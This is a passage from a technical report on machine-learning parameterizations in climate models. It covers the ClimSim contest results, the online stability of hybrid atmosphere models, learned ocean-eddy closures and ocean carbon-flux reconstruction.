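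All five winning designs treat the column as a sequence of levels. This makes physical sense because air, rain and radiation move up and down the column. The first-place team used the Squeezeformer, a network invented for speech recognition. It combines convolution with attention, which lets each level draw on information from any other. The second-place team used a recurrent network, which works through the levels one by one in both directions, carrying information from each level to the next. The third-place team built its own mixture of all these techniques, the fourth adapted an image-recognition network, and the fifth used recurrent layers on top of a compressed summary of the column.

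The winners had other ideas beyond architecture. The first-place network also predicted the size of its own error. The runners-up penalized errors in the differences between adjacent levels, so that the predicted profile had the right shape as well as roughly the right values.

CLIST's *LEAP* (2024), a partial copy of the standings from 15 July 2024, shows 22nd place with a score of 0.78, 46th with 0.76 and 274th with 0.68. Scores were closer together further down, and the team in 561st place still had 0.66. Hundreds of teams beat the climate scientists' strongest entry, a convolutional network called a U-Net, and the winners beat it by a wide margin.

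That margin had little to do with the winning architectures. Lin and colleagues, whose work LEAP mainly funded, took one design from each of the five winning teams and trained it alongside the U-Net, with the same inputs, data scaling and number of passes through the data. They trained each of the six designs in five different setups, three times per setup from different random starting weights, for 90 networks in all. Under equal conditions the gap almost disappeared. The Squeezeformer was still the best on every variable and the third-place design the worst, but the differences were small, and the best scores did not beat the U-Net's earlier published results on every measure.

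Lin and colleagues think a trick involving clouds in the stratosphere may be the explanation. Liquid cloud hardly exists there, so its R² is as unstable as that of rain in a desert, and the U-Net's was negative. Many contestants skipped the network for these outputs and filled in −*q*/1200, where *q* is the amount of liquid cloud. Since a step lasts 1,200 seconds, this removes all the cloud by the end of the step, which is usually what happens. If all 368 outputs count equally, one with an R² of −10 instead of 0 lowers the overall score by almost 0.03, about the gap between 46th and 91st place. A contestant could thus climb the table by handling a few nearly empty outputs well, without modeling storms any better. The winning entries were also weighted averages of several very different networks, which improves R² but is awkward to run in a climate model.

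Still, the contest was probably the largest search yet for a network design for this problem, and it showed that quite different designs perform about equally well. Their remaining errors are also similar. In the tropics, the networks that Lin and colleagues trained made the air too moist near the ground and too dry higher up, and these errors grew with the intensity of the rain. They were in the same direction for every architecture, setup and starting point. The researchers conclude that a more sophisticated network of the same single-answer type is unlikely to fix them.

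They suggest penalizing such average errors directly during training. Their training method may also have contributed to these errors. All 90 networks minimized the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. For a lopsided quantity like rain, with many small values and a few huge ones, this pulls predictions away from the average and toward the more common small values. Retraining the networks with plain squared errors would show how much of the shared error comes from the Huber loss.

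Some errors varied among the networks. The extra inputs greatly reduced the error in average warming. All 90 retrained networks had an error in cloud water and ice that was absent from the first- and second-place teams' own predictions. Lin and colleagues suspect this error comes from a rule they imposed on their networks, which splits cloud into liquid and ice by temperature. They kept the rule because it helps once the network runs inside a climate model, where a better offline score does not guarantee a better simulation.

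### What the training simulation gets wrong

Even a network with a perfect score would only reproduce E3SM's embedded cloud models, which have their own faults. They are two-dimensional, so air can move up, down and along the row but not around an obstacle. They can't resolve clouds narrower than 2 km, which include much of the low cloud that shades the oceans. They also still use formulas for turbulence and for the formation of droplets and ice, so ClimSim moves the parameterization problem to a smaller scale, where it does less harm.

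A storm in one of the small models also can't cross into the next column of the coarse model. When it leaves one end of the row, it comes back in at the other. In the low-resolution version, which the scientists used to train nearly all the networks described here, a row of 64 columns is only 128 km long but has to represent a box about 1,300 km wide.

Other omissions bear directly on climate change. The simulation repeats the average sea temperatures of 2005 to 2014 every year, so it has no El Niño, and the ocean does not respond to the atmosphere. Particles such as soot and sulfate have no effect on clouds or sunlight in the simulation, although in reality pollution changes how bright clouds are. Lin and colleagues call the missing link between particles and clouds the chief limitation, and write that fixing it in this version of E3SM depends on new funding.

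The team did not save all the data needed to force a network to conserve energy and water exactly. ClimSim omits the amount of radiation leaving the top of the column, which is needed to balance the energy budget. It also omits the rain and snow still falling at the end of a step, which leaves the water budget off by a couple of percent.

The most serious gap for projections is that all ten years come from a single climate, the weakness that the 2018 warming tests had exposed. Yu and colleagues suggested a makeshift test, training on the colder columns and checking the result on the warmer ones, but they cautioned that warm and cold columns today also differ in location. They planned to add simulations of several future climates soon, but Lin and colleagues still list the single climate among the dataset's limitations.

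## Running the trained networks inside a climate model

Every score in the Kaggle contest came from stored data, which gives a network a correct description of the air at the start of each 20-minute step. In a running climate model, only the first step starts from a correct description. After that, the network's inputs include the results of its own earlier predictions. Yu and colleagues point out that a simulated year has 26,280 steps. Researchers call a test on stored data offline and a test inside the running model online. A network that does very well offline can still make the climate model fail within days.

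### How a small error becomes a false climate

Take the temperature at one height in one column. Suppose the network's prediction is wrong by ε at every step, and the model multiplies whatever error is already there by a factor *g*. Then

error after the next step = *g* × (error now) + ε

Suppose ε is 0.001 K, too small to affect an offline score much. If *g* is 0.999, the model removes a thousandth of the existing error at each step, and the error levels off at ε/(1 − *g*), or 1 K. If *g* is 1.001, the error passes 7 K after 30 days and 70 K after 60, though a real run would crash before then. Offline training makes ε small but does little to control *g*, because *g* depends on how the network responds to slightly wrong inputs, and the stored data contain only correct ones.

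In a real model thousands of errors interact and *g* changes with the weather, but the same two outcomes appear: the run settles into a slightly wrong climate, or it runs away. In Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, the runaway seems to have begun with clouds high above the tropics. Step by step, and with invented amounts, it would go roughly like this:

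1. The winds carry a trace of liquid cloud up to a level where the air is at −70°C. Liquid cloud can't last there, and the embedded cloud model would remove all of it. The network removes most of it and leaves 1 milligram per kilogram of air.
2. Twenty minutes later, the model's equations have moved the leftover cloud with the wind and added a new trace from below. The total goes into the network as input. The training data have hardly any examples with this much liquid in such cold air, so the network extrapolates, and this time it leaves 2 milligrams.
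3. The network also predicts how sunlight and infrared radiation heat the air. Because its input now contains a cloud that shouldn't exist, it gets the heating wrong as well. The next step starts with errors in both cloud and temperature, further from anything in the training data.

By the tenth month of one of the team's runs, the model had far too much liquid cloud near the top of the tropical troposphere and too much ice in the stratosphere above it. The temperature error then grew quickly. Hu and colleagues present the cloud loop as a hypothesis, but they have good evidence for it, because the drift stopped when they prevented such clouds from forming.

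### The first stable runs with ClimSim data

Yu and colleagues built ClimSim-Online so that people without climate-modeling experience could run this kind of test. It packages E3SM, the model behind the ClimSim dataset, in a software container. The user supplies a trained network, which the container runs in place of the embedded cloud models. The low-resolution version fits on a laptop.

Two runs of any climate model soon have different weather, because the atmosphere is chaotic, so the researchers compare monthly or multi-year averages. Their main measure is

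RMSE = √[Σᵢ *w*ᵢ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²]

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the average in grid cell *i* with the network, *y*ᵢ is the average in the original model, and *w*ᵢ is the cell's share of the atmosphere's mass. Even the original model doesn't score zero against itself. Tiny rounding differences between repeated runs grow until their monthly averages differ by up to about 1 K in temperature and 0.5 grams of water vapor per kilogram of air.

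Hu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA and Harvard, ran the experiment that ClimSim-Online uses as its example. LEAP's award supported one of the nine authors. The team trained four kinds of network in three versions each, and ran each of the twelve for a simulated year or until it crashed.

All three simple, fully connected networks crashed within three months. The U-Nets, which process the column at several levels of detail, all finished the year, but the temperature error exceeded 10 K in some runs. A second set of U-Nets also received data from the previous two time steps and information about the large-scale winds. These inputs raised the offline scores but had no clear effect on the online errors.

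The fourth set added two rules about clouds. Under the first, the network predicts only the total amount of cloud, and the model treats it as all liquid above 0°C, all ice below −20°C, and a mixture in between, as the embedded cloud model does. The second removes any cloud above the tropopause, the lower boundary of the stratosphere, where rising air normally stops. With both rules, the temperature error stayed near 2 K and the water vapor error stayed below 1 gram per kilogram.

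Offline, the first rule made little difference to most scores, and the second played no part. Anyone choosing networks by R² could easily have missed the change that fixed the model. The team also trained an extra network to recognize where clouds would vanish or stay unchanged. It was right more than 94% of the time at every level, but adding it to the model had little effect on the average climate.

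Two of the constrained U-Nets then simulated five years, and stopped only because the computing center limits jobs to 24 hours. Their five-year average temperatures were off by 0.99 K and 1.21 K, and water vapor by 0.33 and 0.25 grams per kilogram. The error in average rainfall was 0.96 mm a day, about a third of the global average. Hourly rainfall was right across most of its range, including downpours that occur about once in a million samples, but rarer extremes were missing.

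The lower tropical atmosphere was also too dry, and this error reached roughly its five-year size within the first simulated day. Researchers could therefore discard many bad networks after a run of a few days.

The networks' speed was disappointing. On one machine with four graphics processors, the original model simulated 9.9 years a day, the simple network 10.1 and the U-Net only 5.2. The comparison is unfair to the networks because they ran on ordinary processors, while the original's cloud models used the graphics processors. Lin and colleagues later moved the networks to graphics processors and reported a fourfold speedup. That would put the U-Net at about 20 years a day, but they used eight graphics processors, not four, so its advantage over the original is still uncertain. Even 20 years a day would be only about double the original's speed, far from the twentyfold gain that Rasp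 and colleagues reported for their physics calculations in 2018.

### What happened to the contest winners

Lin and colleagues put all 90 of their contest-inspired networks into the same low-resolution model and aimed for five simulated years with each.

| Setup | Result online |
|---|---|
| Standard | All stable except the fourth-place design, which drifted badly |
| Network also predicts its own error | One crash in the fourth year; one other run with a large temperature error |
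| Extra penalty on differences between levels | One crash in the fifth year |
| Inputs scaled in three ways at once | Only the two designs without convolution ran without trouble |
| Extra inputs, including the previous two steps | First-place design crashed within ten days; two of three third-place networks failed; fourth-place design had the lowest temperature error of all |

The first-place Squeezeformer with the extra inputs performed best offline but failed fastest online. Lin and colleagues wonder whether its attention layers pick up patterns between distant levels that have no physical basis and stop working once the model drifts.

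Stability in this setting has nevertheless become much easier to achieve. Six different designs all produced stable runs in at least one setup, which the team calls a milestone. All 90 networks used Hu and colleagues' temperature rule for clouds, which probably explains much of the stability. The model's boxes are also about 1,300 km wide, and Lin and colleagues still describe stable, accurate runs with ClimSim's high-resolution version as future work.

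The best results improved on those of Hu and colleagues by 11% for temperature, 8% for moisture and about 20% for liquid cloud. Each figure comes from a different network, and none of the 90 networks beat the earlier results on every variable. With so many attempts, some would beat those results by luck. Only one network improved on the earlier result for moisture, and it was a U-Net, the design Hu and colleagues had used.

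Some of the networks that crashed differed from stable ones only in the random numbers they started with. A modeling center can train several networks and keep the one that best reproduces today's climate, but it can't use the same test to tell which will perform well in the climate of 2060.

Nearly all the runs were too warm high above the poles, held too little water vapor in the tropics, and produced too few extreme downpours. The extra inputs partly corrected the shortage of downpours.

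### Keeping the old formula in reserve

A network that can estimate its own error offers another safeguard. In Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the Training Data*, a team based mainly at the German Aerospace Center moved a ClimSim-trained convection network into the ICON climate model. ICON's conventional convection formula kept running alongside it, and the model blended the two:

result = *λ* × (network) + (1 − *λ*) × (conventional formula)

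The network's weight *λ* falls from 1 to 0 as its estimate of its own error rises. In the version that simulated rainfall best, ICON uses only the network in the 10% of cases with the lowest estimated error, only the old formula in the 40% with the highest, and a blend of the two in the rest. If the cases in ICON are distributed as they were in the team's validation data, the network's average weight is only about 35%.

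Compared with one year of satellite and rain-gauge data, this mixture's average rainfall by latitude was off by 0.39 mm a day. The conventional formula was off by 0.49, and the network alone, which was supposed to replace it, by 0.60. The team picked the mixture because it did best on this measure, so the result probably overstates its advantage. On the other hand, engineers had tuned ICON only for the conventional formula.

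Heuer and colleagues also penalized the network for creating or destroying energy, water and momentum. Even small errors matter, because one watt per square meter of heat created by the network would warm the air above by about 3 K in a year if nothing carried the heat away. A heavy penalty lowered the offline R² from about 0.89 to 0.63, yet one network trained that way gave a much better map of water vapor than the conventional formula when run inside the climate model. A lighter penalty gave smaller gains in both water vapor and rain.

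For long runs, the team added random noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to produce sensible outputs from slightly wrong inputs. This affects *g* in the earlier formula. Both the mixture and the network alone then ran stably for 20 simulated years. Adding a network made ICON run about half as fast.

### A sea four degrees warmer

None of these runs tested the hybrid in a warmer climate, and using it for projections would require such a test. Researchers usually do this by warming the sea surface by 4 K everywhere and comparing the hybrid with a physics-based model given the same sea surface temperatures.

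The best result so far comes from outside LEAP. In *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*, Han, Zhang and colleagues report a simulation that stayed stable for ten years with the sea 4 K warmer, using a network trained only on today's climate. They used CAM5, an older atmosphere component of CESM, with real continents and grid boxes about 2 degrees wide. They trained the network on one simulated year of output from embedded cloud models, sampled at 2,400 of the planet's 13,824 grid columns. The network handled clouds and convection, and the usual formulas handled radiation.

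The warm run matched the embedded-cloud version of the model, including its extreme rain, about as well as the run for today's climate did. The change between the two climates was also similar to the change in the physics-based versions. Matching the change is the harder test, because a model can simulate both climates reasonably well and still get the difference between them wrong. The team believes it is the first to pass this test.

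Several differences may explain why this network succeeded when Rasp and colleagues' network, which had coped with 2 K, failed at 4 K. Han and colleagues removed ingredients one at a time. The model became unstable without a record of the previous two steps, and it was less accurate without the radiation and land inputs or with less training data. Their network is also convolutional, and they penalized errors in the energy budget of moist air during training. Continents and seasons probably helped too, because they expose a network to a much wider range of atmospheric conditions.

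The need for memory may be specific to this model. Most of Lin and colleagues' networks ran stably without memory, and some of them crashed when they used it.

A more direct remedy is to train on a warm climate. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) describes a convection network that was trained on the present climate and lost accuracy in one 4 K warmer. A second network, trained on the warmer climate, worked well in both and even outperformed the first in today's climate. This is probably because a warmer planet still has cold air near its poles, while today's planet has nothing like a warmer planet's tropics. The drawback is that researchers must also run the computationally intensive detailed simulation for the warm climate and trust its results.

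Climate-invariant learning avoids that drawback by changing the inputs. In a warmer world, the amount of vapor leaves its old range, but relative humidity still runs from 0 to about 100%, so a network that receives relative humidity still gets values within the range it was trained on. Beucler and colleagues designed such transformations by hand from physical knowledge. In *CERA* (2025), Liu and O'Gorman compare their method with that one, using a simulation with a sea 4 K warmer. The U-Nets of Hu and colleagues already take relative humidity as an input, but they also take plain temperature, which does leave its old range. Han and colleagues cite offline tests in favor of the approach, but offline success is a weak guide to how a network performs inside a climate model, as the Squeezeformer showed.

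### Training through the running model

Google's NeuralGCM addresses the problem by training its network inside the running model. Its developers wrote the wind equations in a form that a computer can differentiate and added a network to handle everything else. During training, the whole model runs for many steps before the computer compares the result with real weather and traces the error back through every step. This penalizes errors that grow, which offline training can't do. E3SM is written in Fortran, and Hu and colleagues think it would be very hard to make a full climate model of that kind differentiable.

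NeuralGCM is also trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. A ClimSim network can be expected, at best, to match the simulation it was trained on, which has its own errors. Heuer and colleagues found that ClimSim's average rainfall by latitude is off by 0.88 mm a day, a larger error than that of ICON with its conventional formula.

The results are good for today's climate. Yu and colleagues report errors in annual average temperature of 0.61 K at a height of about 1.5 km and 1.05 K at about 12 km, relative to the reanalysis. Chen, Leung and colleagues simulated 1979 to 2014 with a coarser version in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026). It reproduced the rainfall pattern of El Niño winters better than conventional models typically do, but it made North Pacific storms 50 to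 63% too strong and too broad by their third day.

Chen and colleagues then warmed the sea in NeuralGCM by 2 K and by 4 K. With 2 K of warming, the air near the surface warmed by 1.9 K, close to what conventional models would give. With 4 K, it warmed by only 3.0 K, compared with 4.2 K in conventional models. Rain increased by about 4.1% per degree, compared with 3.4% in conventional models. The Southern Hemisphere's belt of westerly winds moved toward the equator, while in conventional models it moves toward the pole. The upper tropical atmosphere cooled, which the researchers consider unphysical. NeuralGCM's inputs didn't include carbon dioxide or ozone, so it probably learned from the historical record that the upper air cools whenever the surface warms.

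The paper's overall assessment is favorable, whereas Han and colleagues write that NeuralGCM failed this kind of test, citing its developers' earlier runs. The new results support Han and colleagues more than the paper's summary suggests. Chen and colleagues expect the model to warm too little because it lacks land feedbacks, but that doesn't easily explain why the warming per degree drops from 0.97 at 2 K to 0.75 at 4 K. The conventional models could also be wrong. But if a hybrid's result differs from theirs on the direction of a wind shift, the difference needs a physical explanation before anyone should plan around the hybrid's result.

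### Doing without the equations, or without the network

Full emulators go further than NeuralGCM and replace the equations for the winds as well. The best-known family is ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. An emulator takes little computing power to run because it can take long time steps and contains no small cloud models or conventional solver. This makes it attractive for work that needs thousands of simulated years, such as estimating the odds of a rare drought. It also doesn't have to fit into old Fortran code.

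Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which ACE2 started in November, with that month's unusual sea temperatures held in place, and reproduced El Niño's effects around the world the following winter. It may have had trouble with seasons more extreme than any in its training data. Hybrids share this weakness, but an emulator has fewer safeguards. If a hybrid's network goes wrong in a warmer world, its equations for the winds still hold. Training an emulator on simulations of warmer climates would help, but the emulator would inherit the errors of the model that produced them.

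The opposite approach simulates storms directly everywhere, with boxes of 5 km or less. Such a model needs no deep-convection network, and its storms can travel freely, unlike those in ClimSim's embedded models. But going from 100 km boxes to 5 km multiplies the computation by about 8,000, and projections need many runs with different emissions and starting weather. These models also still need some formulas, and Yu and colleagues estimate that simulating cloud formation accurately takes a resolution of 100 m or finer.

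Storm-resolving models may turn out to be most useful as a source of training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Global climate modeling with improved precipitation characteristics by learning physics*, trained networks on just 80 days of a global 5 km simulation, aiming to replace all the conventional physics formulas in a model with 120 km boxes. Training on a global simulation avoids the artificial walls between ClimSim's columns, but it brings back the problem of deciding which motions count as small-scale. Heuer and colleagues report that an earlier network of theirs, trained on two months of such data, improved extreme rain but blurred the results and distorted temperature and water vapor. Most existing ICON datasets of this type also save the full state of the air only every few hours, which is too seldom for training.

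The table sets the main hybrids side by side. Their errors use different yardsticks and can't rank the models.

| Hybrid | Box width | Longest run | Error in today's climate | Sea 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net in E3SM (Hu and colleagues) | 1,300 km | 5 years | 1.0 to 1.2 K, against the original model | Not tested |
| Mixture in ICON (Heuer and colleagues) | 160 km | 20 years | Rain by latitude 0.39 mm a day, against observations | Not tested |
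| Network in CAM5 (Han and colleagues) | About 250 km | 10 years | Close to the embedded-cloud version | Stable for 10 years, with a similar response |
| NeuralGCM (Chen and colleagues) | About 300 km | 36 years | El Niño rain pattern better than most conventional models | Air warms 3.0 K instead of 4.2 K |

All four take the sea temperature as given. In a real projection the ocean responds to the atmosphere, so an error in the clouds would change the sea temperature, which would in turn affect the clouds. Errors can grow through this additional feedback loop.

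### Whether any of this has reached CESM

When LEAP began, NCAR said the plan was to train networks on observations and detailed simulations, then work with modelers to build them into CESM. *NCAR will collaborate on new initiative to integrate AI with climate modeling* (Snider, 2021) identifies clouds as one of the processes that most needed this approach.

No LEAP-trained atmospheric component has been confirmed to run in a released version of CESM. The LEAP-supported experiments used E3SM, and *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) gives stable integration into E3SM as the ClimSim project's goal. Han and colleagues used a CESM atmosphere, but their team came from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, Fudan University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and they ran a research version of an older model.

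Their result makes the plan look more feasible, since it shows that a network can run inside NCAR's code for a decade, even in a warm climate. A released component would also need to work with an interactive ocean and with pollution particles that affect clouds. It would have to run for centuries at CESM's usual resolution of about 100 km, without someone picking from each batch the network that happens to work.

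## Learned components and data products for the ocean, land and ice

The ocean component, which must supply the sea temperatures in a real projection, also has a subgrid problem. Most of the ocean's kinetic energy is in eddies, swirls 10 to 100 km across that break off from currents like the Gulf Stream. Global ocean models typically use grid boxes 25 to 100 km wide, so they simulate eddies poorly or not at all.

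Laure Zanna of New York University (NYU), LEAP's geoscience director, leads a long-running effort to learn their effect from data. NOAA, other NSF grants and, in recent years, Schmidt Sciences funded most of this work, so the results are not LEAP's. Schmidt Sciences pays for a project called M²LInES, which the group's website, Zanna Research, lists separately from LEAP. But NYU wrote when LEAP began that its ocean work for the center would run in tandem with a Schmidt-funded project, so LEAP can draw on what the group has learned.

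### What eddies do to a current

The Earth's rotation and the layering of light water over dense water keep the ocean's large-scale flow nearly horizontal. In such a flow, energy tends to pass from small eddies to larger ones and to the main currents, whereas in a stirred cup of coffee, large swirls break up into smaller ones until friction turns their motion into heat. Ocean eddies can also sharpen a current, which friction would blur, by pushing momentum from its edges toward its core.

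Eddies also move heat by carrying warm and cold water in opposite directions. Wind tilts the ocean's layers, which stores potential energy, and eddies draw on that energy as they flatten the layers. In a model without eddies, the layers are too steep and the currents have too little kinetic energy. Modelers also add extra viscosity to keep the simulation stable, which removes more kinetic energy.

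To measure the missing effect, researchers run a fine-grid model, smooth its currents onto a coarse grid, and calculate

*S* = (⟨*u*⟩·∇)⟨*u*⟩ − ⟨(*u*·∇)*u*⟩

Here *u* is the horizontal velocity, the brackets stand for smoothing, and (*u*·∇)*u* is the change in velocity caused by water carrying its own momentum along. A coarse model would compute the first term from smoothed currents. The second term is the fine model's result, smoothed afterward. The difference, *S*, is the acceleration missing from the coarse model.

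A simple case shows why the coarse currents contain information about this push. Take a box of width Δ in which the eastward velocity is *ax* and the northward velocity is *bx*, where *x* is the distance from the middle. Both velocities average to zero, so the coarse model has no current there and carries no momentum through the box. But the average of their product, which is the momentum actually carried, is *ab*Δ²/12. Here *a* and *b* are velocity gradients, which a coarse model can estimate from neighboring boxes to calculate the missing transport. For real eddies, this expression is only the first term of a series.

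### A short formula instead of a network

In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, Zanna and Bolton (2020) used a computer to search for the formula. They simulated a square, wind-driven ocean basin, once as a single layer with 3.75 km boxes and once with 15 levels and 7.5 km boxes. From each run they took 1,000 snapshots four days apart and smoothed them onto a 30 km grid. They trained on half the snapshots and kept the rest for testing.

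The search had three steps:

1. The researchers computed a library of candidate terms from the smoothed velocities, such as products of gradients. They admitted only terms that move momentum around without creating any.
2. The algorithm fitted *S* as a weighted sum of all the terms and estimated how uncertain each weight was.
3. It threw out the terms whose weights were too uncertain, fitted the rest again, and repeated this until the weights settled.

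In the single-layer ocean, the strictest setting left one term, which explained about 20% of the variance in *S*. Three terms explained about half, and six more would have raised that to as much as 80%. In the ocean with 15 levels, five terms explained about 70%. Their weights were within roughly 10% of each other, so Zanna and Bolton replaced them with a single number, *κ*:

*S*ₓ = *κ* [∂ₓ(*E* − *ζD*) + ∂ᵧ(*ζD̃*)]

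*S*ᵧ = *κ* [∂ₓ(*ζD̃*) + ∂ᵧ(*E* + *ζD*)]

*E* = (*ζ*² + *D*² + *D̃*²)/2

The subscripts *x* and *y* mean east and north, and ∂ₓ and ∂ᵧ are rates of change in those directions. The vorticity *ζ* measures how fast the water spins, and *D* and *D̃* measure how fast the flow shears and stretches it. All three are sums or differences of velocity gradients, so every term is a product of two gradients, as in the box example. The fitted *κ* was −8.7 × 10⁸ m², close in magnitude to the area of a 30 km box.

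The algorithm fitted the eastward and northward forces separately, but the same cross term, *ζD̃*, appeared in both. Angular momentum is conserved only if these two terms match. Because this requirement was not built into the algorithm, the match is a good sign that it found physics rather than an accident of the data.

Anstey and Zanna had already derived most of the formula, the part without *E*, by hand in 2017. The discovered version was clearly better on stored data, but when the researchers ran the single-layer version in a simple ocean model, its effect on the flow was almost indistinguishable from that of the older formula. The word "discovery" also overstates what the search did, since an expert had chosen suitable terms for the library it searched.

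The eddies' effect on temperature was harder to model. A four-term formula explained 54% of the variance on stored data, but it made the effect much too weak and failed near the basin's northern edge.

Zanna and Perezhogin (2026), in *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures*, relied less on a fixed library by having their program also build its own terms from derivatives and products. The program scores each term by its correlation with *S*, minus a small penalty for length. The data came from a global climate model with a 0.1° ocean grid, whose boxes are about 10 km wide. The leading term was again a product of gradients, nearly the same as one that follows from theory. It predicted *S* better than the full theoretical formula because it left out a part that mostly adds noise. The researchers haven't yet run it in an ocean model. They also suspect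 that the eddies' push depends on how the flow changed in the recent past, but the data were sampled every five days, which is too infrequent to show this.

A short formula has practical advantages over a network. It is easy to write in Fortran, whereas the first challenge Perezhogin (2023) listed for networks, in a talk at a CESM meeting, was the barrier between Fortran and Python. A formula may also generalize better. Ross and colleagues (2022) compared many learned schemes in a simplified ocean and found that their equation-based scheme did about as well as the best of the others, and better in conditions absent from the training data.

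### What changed in an ocean model

Zanna and Bolton first tested the formula online in a single-layer model with 30 km boxes, which was unstable until they halved *κ*. The formula then closed about half the gap in kinetic energy between the coarse and fine models. A neural network trained on the same data came within about 5% of the fine model, though they had to weaken it too.

*A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (Perezhogin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, harder test in MOM6, an ocean model that climate centers use. The team set *κ* to −*γ* times the area of the grid box, so that the formula has less effect as the grid gets finer, and left only *γ* to tune. They began with a bowl-shaped basin and grid boxes about 25 km wide.

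The formula correctly moved energy from the smallest motions to larger ones on stored data, but it did the reverse inside the running model. Noise built up at the scale of single grid boxes, and the large eddies weakened.

Because the formula is short, the team could trace the cause, which is that nothing in it guarantees that the smallest motions lose energy. To fix this, they averaged each stress, the quantity inside the derivatives, with the stresses in the eight neighboring grid boxes. The box itself gets a weight of 4/16, the four boxes beside it 2/16 each, and the four at the corners 1/16 each. For a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the noisiest pattern a grid can hold, this gives (4 − 8 + 4)/16, or zero. The team applied the average four times. In a second version, they also removed the large-scale part of the gradients before putting them into the formula.

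The next test used NeverWorld2, an idealized ocean with 15 layers, a mid-ocean ridge and a channel like the Drake Passage south of Cape Horn. On a 1/4° grid with no eddy scheme, it had about a third of the kinetic energy of the smoothed fine-grid reference. Each version of the formula roughly tripled that energy. The table gives the typical errors against the 1/32° reference, along with those of a conventional scheme that uses negative viscosity to return energy to the currents.

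| Model with 1/4° boxes | Layer depth, Drake Passage | Layer depth, mid-ocean ridge | Sea surface height |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eddy scheme | 52.1 m | 40.3 m | 10.1 cm |
| Conventional scheme | 27.8 m | 20.7 m | 7.1 cm |
| Formula, smoothed | 34.5 m | 20.8 m | 9.0 cm |
| Formula, smoothed, small-scale gradients only | 26.9 m | 18.4 m | 8.0 cm |

The better version of the formula does slightly better than the conventional scheme on layer depth and worse on sea surface height. I would call that a draw if the formula had not needed so much adjustment. It carries over from one grid to another much better than from one simulated ocean to another. In the basin, *γ* was 1 for one version and 2 for the other, and those values worked for a range of box sizes. In NeverWorld2, both versions needed a *γ* of 2.5, a different way of computing the terms on the grid, and a limiter to stop strong eddies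 from growing without bound.

The target is also partly a matter of choice. Perezhogin and colleagues tuned the model to match the kinetic energy of the reference smoothed to 1°, but the model's distribution of energy among small eddies matched the reference smoothed to half a degree. Nobody has a rule for which one a 1/4° model should match.

### A network that respects units

In a later study the group went back to a network and tried to make it work on grids it hadn't seen. If the velocity gradients stay the same and the boxes shrink from 0.9° to 0.4°, the missing momentum transport should fall to about a fifth, because it goes with the square of the width. An ordinary network has no way of knowing this. Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025), in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*, built the rule in:

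*T* = Δ² ‖*X*‖² × network(*X*/‖*X*‖)

*X* is a list of 27 numbers, the spin, shear and stretch in a box and its eight neighbors, and ‖*X*‖ is their overall magnitude. The network receives only the pattern of these gradients, as numbers between −1 and 1. The factors in front restore the magnitude and the units.

The team trained this network and an ordinary one only on data from a depth of 5 m on a 0.9° grid. On new data of the same kind, both had an R² of 0.81. On a 0.4° grid, the ordinary network's R² fell to −2.71 because its predictions were far too large, while the rescaled network's rose to 0.87. The ordinary network recovered when the researchers added the other grids and depths to its training, so the rescaling rule mainly reduces the amount of training data needed, which is useful where data are scarce.

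They then ran a smaller version in a global ocean and sea-ice model at 1/4° for 60 simulated years, driven by past weather. Kinetic energy rose in the expected places, potential energy in the Southern Ocean fell by 12%, and errors near the Gulf Stream shrank. The conventional scheme had nearly the same effects. But with either scheme, three global measures were further from observations than with neither: the average temperature, the flow through the Drake Passage, and the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north.

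Perezhogin and colleagues point out that other parts of the model may have been compensating for the missing eddies, so the whole model would need retuning. This is plausible, and a wrong cloud threshold can cause the same problem. Still, the learned scheme only matches a conventional one and makes the simulated global ocean look slightly worse, so using it in projections isn't yet justified.

### Filling in the ocean's carbon record

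Eddy researchers can at least generate as much training data as they can afford. Galen McKinley's group at Columbia's Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory (LDEO) has to work with the measurements that exist. The ocean has absorbed about a quarter of human carbon dioxide emissions each year since the 1960s. To tell whether climate policy is slowing the build-up in the air, governments need to know how much of any change is due to the ocean. The amount that crosses the surface is

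flux = *k* × *s* × (pCO₂ of the sea − pCO₂ of the air)

where pCO₂ is the pressure that carbon dioxide exerts, *s* is its solubility, and *k* is the speed of the exchange, which depends mainly on the wind. A negative flux means that the ocean takes up carbon. The value for the air is well known, but the value for the sea comes from scattered measurements with large gaps in the Southern Hemisphere, above all in winter.

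*Explicit physical knowledge in machine learning for ocean carbon flux reconstruction* (Bennington, Galjanic and McKinley, 2022) describes a method for filling gaps in ocean carbon data that subtracts the effects of known physics before the machine learning begins. NSF's record of the paper lists LEAP's award, and NOAA also funded the work.

The physics in question is the effect of temperature. Warming seawater raises its pCO₂ by about 4% per degree, which chemists have measured well. But a warm surface also mixes less with the carbon-rich water below and lets plankton grow, and both lower pCO₂. A program trained on the raw measurements has to disentangle these opposing effects. The team therefore calculated the direct one,

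temperature part = mean pCO₂ × exp[0.0423 × (temperature − mean temperature)]

and subtracted it from each measurement. Suppose a patch of sea averages 360 microatmospheres and is 5°C warmer than usual. Temperature alone would raise it to 445. If a ship measures 400, the residual is −45, and the program has to explain only that. In the subtropics, where temperature dominates, residuals are around 10 microatmospheres. Nearer the poles they can reach 100.

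The team predicted the residual with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the error left by those before it. The final model had 1,000 trees of up to seven levels. Its inputs, all with nearly global coverage, were sea temperature, salinity, chlorophyll (a sign of plankton), the depth of the mixed surface layer, carbon dioxide in the air, location and time of year. The model predicted the residual for every month and every 1° square, and the team then added the temperature part back.

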